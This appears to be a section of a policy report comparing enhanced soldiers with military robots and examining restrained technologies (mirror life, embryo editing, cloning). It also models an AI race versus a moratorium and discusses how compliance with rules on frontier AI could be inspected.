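Nobody publishes a comparable price for an enhanced soldier, so in the comparison below only the robot's price has a source, and the other figures are assumptions. Suppose an army must make 1,000 supply runs under threat from drones. Each run needs either two soldiers, each with a 2% chance of being killed or wounded, or one robot at $20,000, the middle of the Ukrainian range. The army loses a robot on one run in five. A $2 dose of a wakefulness drug cuts each soldier's risk by a fortieth. An expensive enhancement, such as an implant or a powered suit, costs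 $30,000 for each of 100 soldiers and cuts the risk by a tenth.

| Method | Extra cost | Casualties | Cost per casualty avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary soldiers | None | 40 | – |
| Soldiers with the drug | $4,000 | 39 | $4,000 |
| Soldiers with the expensive enhancement | $3 million | 36 | $750,000 |
| Robots | $4 million | 0 | $100,000 |

The drug is the cheapest way to prevent a casualty, but it prevents only one of the 40. The robots prevent all of them and cost not much more than the expensive enhancement.

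Over 1,000 runs, each enhanced soldier makes only 20 trips. At a 1.8% risk per trip, an enhanced soldier would last about 55 trips on average, and using the enhancement for that long would lower the cost of each casualty avoided only to about $270,000. When a soldier is badly hurt, the army also loses its investment, in addition to the human loss.

The result depends heavily on the robot's price. In Novyny.LIVE's *$10K Ukrainian combat robots outperform $400K Western systems*, a Ukrainian commander says Western ground robots cost $400,000 each. At that price, with the same losses, robots would cost $2 million for each casualty avoided, and the expensive enhancement would be better value. The commander leads a robot unit and has reason to praise Ukrainian designs, but a rich army could still be comparing enhancement with overpriced robots.

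The example also leaves out the robots' operators, whom the enemy can attack. But one Ukrainian robot model can carry up to 400 kilograms, according to Srugim, so a robot might do the work of more than two soldiers.

Some jobs will still need people. The Ukrainian commander expects robots to take over as much as 80% of soldiers' tasks but never to replace soldiers completely. Dengg thinks machines may win the fight for a piece of ground, but only people can then take control of it. Soldiers who search houses or guard prisoners might still benefit from enhancement, though there would be fewer of them.

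### Which races feed each other

Drones and robots compete most directly with enhancements that make a soldier stronger, faster or harder to tire, because a defence ministry can buy either to do the same job. The competition is already one-sided in Ukraine. Money.bg's *Украйна гради военна индустрия за близо $7 милиарда около бойните роботи* puts the country's defence technology market at $6.8 billion in 2025, including $6.3 billion for drones and $252 million for ground robots, which leaves about 4% for everything else. Steered cockroaches and pigeons also compete with drones, so they have to do something a small drone can't.

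By contrast, machines can make cheap help for tired people more valuable. If one operator controls ten robots, a lapse of attention can waste ten machines instead of one. Armies that buy more robots may therefore also want more fatigue sensors and wakefulness drugs, at least until better software lets the robots work without an operator. This demand supports the British and German argument, but for much more modest products than a headquarters of linked brains.

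AI money also funds the other technologies. OpenAI has invested in the brain-interface company Merge Labs, and Sam Altman has invested in the embryo-editing company Preventive. These sums are tiny compared with spending on data centres, so they divert little funding from AI. Enhanced people are unlikely to speed up AI much in return before the 2040s.

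## Why some useful technologies are held back

Governments, companies and scientists choose not to develop or use many technologies that would give them an advantage. Countries don't build every weapon they could, and armies don't issue every drug that keeps soldiers awake.

Developers often hold back a technology because its advantage proves small. The American military gave up on its Iron Man suit because it never worked as planned. Sometimes the technology harms or endangers the side that developed it, as when Pervitin made Luftwaffe pilots overconfident. Laws and professional norms can also deter scientists, who may lose their careers or go to prison for breaking them. Rivals may agree to stop together. In 1995 governments adopted a treaty banning laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, although American and Chinese engineers had already built some.

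An army gives up nothing it wants when it drops a drug that is useless or harms its own soldiers. Such cases are weak evidence about whether people can resist competitive pressure. Cases where laws, norms or agreements held a technology back are better evidence, but only if they stopped someone who stood to gain from using it.

### Temptations that people resisted

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, has a definition that helps to separate these cases. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects situations in which someone could have expected substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, last updated in 2023, gives rough estimates for the three cases the group has investigated:

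| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value given up |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) | Large countries and global organisations | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Vaccine challenge trials | Drug companies and ethics committees | $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives in the Covid-19 pandemic |

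These sums are large, but a rival would not necessarily have gained them. The benefits of a cooler planet would be spread across the world, so a country that paid for geoengineering would receive only a share. The Germans who voted to close nuclear plants feared accidents at home, so their case may not fit the group's own definition.

Challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers, come closer to a case of resisting competitive pressure. A company that used them might have reached the market before its competitors. AI Impacts says ethics committees were reluctant to approve such trials because people hold a committee responsible for a volunteer's death but not for deaths caused by delay. That reluctance applied to every company, however, so none had to hold back while a rival went ahead.

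The group also lists cases it has not investigated, including genetically modified crops in some countries, nuclear explosives in construction, and human genetic engineering.

### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, but life mostly uses only one form of each. Proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, and DNA has right-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Nobody has made one, and evolution can't produce one because it changes organisms in small steps.

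Some scientists wanted to build a mirror-image organism out of curiosity, or because mirror-image molecules could serve as long-lasting drugs that the body's enzymes struggle to break down. The EU, the United States and China all funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019, according to BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*.

In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had hoped to make mirror bacteria, called for a halt to efforts to create them. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024) that immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to stop mirror bacteria. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect them. Mirror bacteria could feed on nutrients whose molecules are identical to their mirror images, spread through ecosystems and cause lethal infections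 in many species, including people. Engineers could make the bacteria dependent on a laboratory chemical, but someone else could fairly easily remove that safeguard once they existed.

The scientists recommended that funders refuse to support work aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and that nobody make a complete set of mirror genes or proteins. They wanted no new restrictions on mirror molecules for medicine.

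The scientists who gave up on creating mirror life lost a chance at fame, but not much else. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) lists one main practical use for mirror bacteria, making mirror-image drugs, and notes that chemists could probably make enough of these without bacteria. The project would also have been expensive. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* reports an estimate that creating mirror life within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, which lasted about 13 years and cost nearly $3.8 billion. The makers would have been in as much danger as anyone else, so the case does not meet AI Impacts' definition.

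A Mint opinion writer asks in *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* why AI researchers haven't followed this example. One likely reason is that AI companies have customers, investors and competitors, whereas nobody was selling mirror bacteria.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025), an American think tank, recommended starting with voluntary commitments and an international code of conduct, which could prepare the way for regulation. Events have roughly followed that order. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails to be in place well before mirror life becomes possible. A UNESCO bioethics committee has joined calls for a global moratorium.

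The United States went further in July, when it published a policy that bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that could, for example, make a virus spread more easily. A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms, according to Wain-Hobson's *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026). Offenders can lose access to funding for up to five years, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). But The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that there is no binding global ban and that many of these restrictions don't cover privately funded work.

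Scientists are also getting better at the techniques needed to make mirror life. In 2026 a team at the University of Minnesota assembled SpudCell, a synthetic cell that copied its own genome, grew and divided for a few generations. SpudCell uses ordinary molecules and is not fully alive. RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (November 2026) estimated that scientists might be able to develop mirror life in 10 to 30 years.

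Not everyone accepts that mirror bacteria would be dangerous. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that mirror versions of short protein fragments have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also expects several common antibiotics to work on mirror bacteria and thinks chemists could make mirror versions of others. Adamala and colleagues had already argued that antibiotics might save some patients, but that nobody could treat every infected plant and animal. The disagreement about immunity is harder to settle, although researchers can test immune responses to mirror molecules without making the bacteria.

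This restraint may be harder to maintain with the mirror ribosome, because a company might have to give up money, which the scientists of 2024 did not. Ribosomes build proteins in cells, and a mirror version could simplify the manufacture of mirror drugs. It would also be an essential part of a mirror bacterium. Some scientists want to rule it out, while others see a useful tool that is still far from a living cell.

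*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the United States commit to never making mirror life, even if it suspects that others are doing so. This differs sharply from most advice about enhanced soldiers. The reasoning is sound, because a second mirror bacterium would be no defence against the first. The paper also recommends working with China from the start and avoiding statements that might provoke competition. Kalra and colleagues still worry about people who dismiss the risk, think they can control it, or imagine that they could aim mirror bacteria at an enemy.

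### Heritable genome editing

He Jiankui faced a stronger temptation because he could make the first gene-edited babies with existing tools. He altered CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The fathers had HIV, but clinics could already prevent infection by washing the sperm. The children therefore gained little from the edit but bore the risk of unintended changes to their DNA.

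In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui, the scientist who created the first gene-edited babies, to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. It found that he and two colleagues had sought fame and profit. Since 2021, anyone in China who implants an edited or cloned human embryo has risked up to seven years in prison. China could have protected him to get ahead in editing children, but it punished him and raised the penalty for others.

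In May 2025 an industry body and two scientific societies, including the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable gene editing. Many of their members treat disease by editing patients' cells in ways that children do not inherit. A scandal over edited babies could frighten regulators and investors away from these treatments too, so the moratorium also serves the members' commercial interests.

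Most parents also lose little from the norm against editing embryos. Couples who risk passing on a serious inherited disease can usually have their embryos tested and choose one without it. Editing would mainly help the rare couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease. Nobody knows which edits would safely produce a large enhancement. The norm has held so far, but the incentive to break it has been weak. The main exception is the fame a scientist could gain by being first.

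Preventive and Manhattan Genomics are nonetheless raising money for research on embryo editing. South Africa's 2024 research ethics guidelines set out conditions under which scientists might do it, though lawyers and bioethicists have questioned whether the country's health law allows this. In *Augmentation Nation*, Bhayana, Dajee and Davis call for allies to ban heritable edits, but they also urge the United States to shape the global rules on enhancement before its rivals do.

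### Human reproductive cloning

Reproductive cloning means producing a child with the same genes as an existing person. It became a serious prospect in 1997, when Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the only lamb from 277 attempts. Many countries passed bans, and the Council of Europe opened a treaty against human cloning for signature in 1998.

Governments could not agree on a worldwide treaty against human cloning because some wanted to ban cloning embryos for research as well, while others wanted to ban only cloned babies. In 2005 the UN General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration. The United States still has no federal law specifically against reproductive cloning. Yet nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a person. Clonaid, a company linked to a religious sect, said in 2002 that it had done so but never produced evidence.

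The technical risk of cloning a person would deter most doctors. When Chinese scientists cloned two macaques in 2018, they needed 79 embryos and 21 surrogate mothers. The potential gain is also small, because a clone of an army's best general would be born with none of the general's experience and could not command for decades.

Cloning has spread where it offers a competitive advantage and fewer people object. In 2016 the Argentine polo player Adolfo Cambiaso won his country's leading tournament on six clones of the same mare. If human cloning had been as safe and useful as horse cloning, the patchwork of national laws might not have stopped it.

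### When a state gains by pausing

Superintelligence, an AI that greatly outperforms people at almost all economically useful work, is much harder to hold back because its promised advantage is enormous. Critics of a moratorium often argue that each country would do better by continuing, whatever the other did. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint from May 2026, models when that would be false.

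Two states each choose once between pausing and racing. A state that pauses takes every precaution. A state that races improves its chance of winning, but if it wins there is a 15% chance that it loses control of the AI. A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so when W is 1 the loser gets nothing. Losing control costs both states C, whoever caused it. If s is a state's own safety level and r its rival's (1 for pausing, 0.85 for racing), its expected payoff is:

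P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

Suppose the states are equally able, W is 1, and losing control is four times as bad as winning is good, so C is 4. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to 82%, using the researchers' figure for well-informed rivals. One state's payoffs are then:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
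|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 0.50 | −0.31 |
| It races | 0.20 | −0.18 |

Each state does best by matching the other. Both would prefer a mutual pause, but a state that expects its rival to race will race too. With these payoffs, a state should pause if it thinks its rival is more than 31% likely to do so. If C were only 2, the threshold would be 79%.

When C is below about 1.6, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and when C is above about 8.9, pausing is. A smaller prize for winning, W, makes a pause easier. When W is 0.7, a mutual pause becomes stable once C reaches about 0.8.

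When one state has a big lead, the two can make different choices. Suppose the leader would win 95% of the time if both made the same choice, and C is 2. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway. Its rival races because that raises its chance of winning from 5% to 19%.

The model's largest weakness is that its pause is really a careful race. When both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence and wins, only safely. Under a real moratorium, nobody would build it. Evenly matched rivals might not mind the difference much, since each would give up only an even chance of winning. But a leader with a 95% chance would give up an almost certain victory, so the model makes a moratorium look far more attractive to the leader than it would be.

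The researchers also describe one of their variables as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their formula somebody always builds it, and the variable affects only who wins. They acknowledge other limits of their model. It has only two states, each state chooses only once, and a state that loses can't go on to build its own system. It also leaves out elections and other domestic politics.

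It is also hard to know what value leaders assign to C. To argue that concern is rising, the researchers cite polls, open letters, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and President Biden's executive order on AI. But President Trump rescinded that order, so the evidence is mixed. The preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025.

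### Restraint, common rules and inspection

A country can safely refuse to make mirror life even if others do not, because having it would bring no protection. It can also ban human cloning alone, since it loses little by doing so. An AI lab that holds back alone loses more and achieves less. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint produced about a quarter of the improvement that a common rule did, and the real labs' pauses in 2026 lasted only weeks.

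A common rule removes the fear of falling behind only if each side believes that the others are obeying it. A signature alone is not enough, since the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then violated it. How much verification a rule needs depends on how much a state could gain by cheating and how much everyone fears disaster. In the moratorium model, states that greatly fear losing control can act on weak assurances that others will comply, while states with milder fears need to be fairly sure.

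Synthetic minds are probably the easiest of the three families of technology to inspect, at least at the frontier. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and a large supply of electricity. Inspectors could track chip sales, compare a data centre's power use with its declared work, and examine records of large training runs. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks trusted and confidential ways of checking claims about frontier AI could reduce the risk of escalation between countries.

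Inspectors would still struggle to tell what the chips were doing, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and a company would not want foreign officials to read its code. The checks would also weaken if engineers learned to train dangerous models with fewer chips. A finished model is even easier to hide, since it can fit on a few hard drives.

Most engineered organisms are hard to inspect for because the equipment used to make them has many innocent uses. Mirror life may be a partial exception, because researchers have good reasons to order short pieces of mirror DNA but hardly any to order a whole mirror genome. A large order would therefore be a much better warning sign than a fermentation tank. Adamala and colleagues suggest monitoring purchases of the building blocks, and BBC Science Focus describes proposals to limit how much mirror DNA companies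 may sell. But a determined state could make its own mirror DNA, and Kalra and colleagues warn that there are few reliable early signs.

Enhanced soldiers would be the hardest to check. Blood and urine tests can detect many drugs, but modafinil soon leaves the body, and a foreign inspector would need access to the troops. Athletes accept testing because sports bodies can ban those who refuse, but nobody has that power over an army. An implant would show up on a scan, and comparing a child's DNA with the parents' might reveal heritable edits, but governments and families could refuse these examinations.
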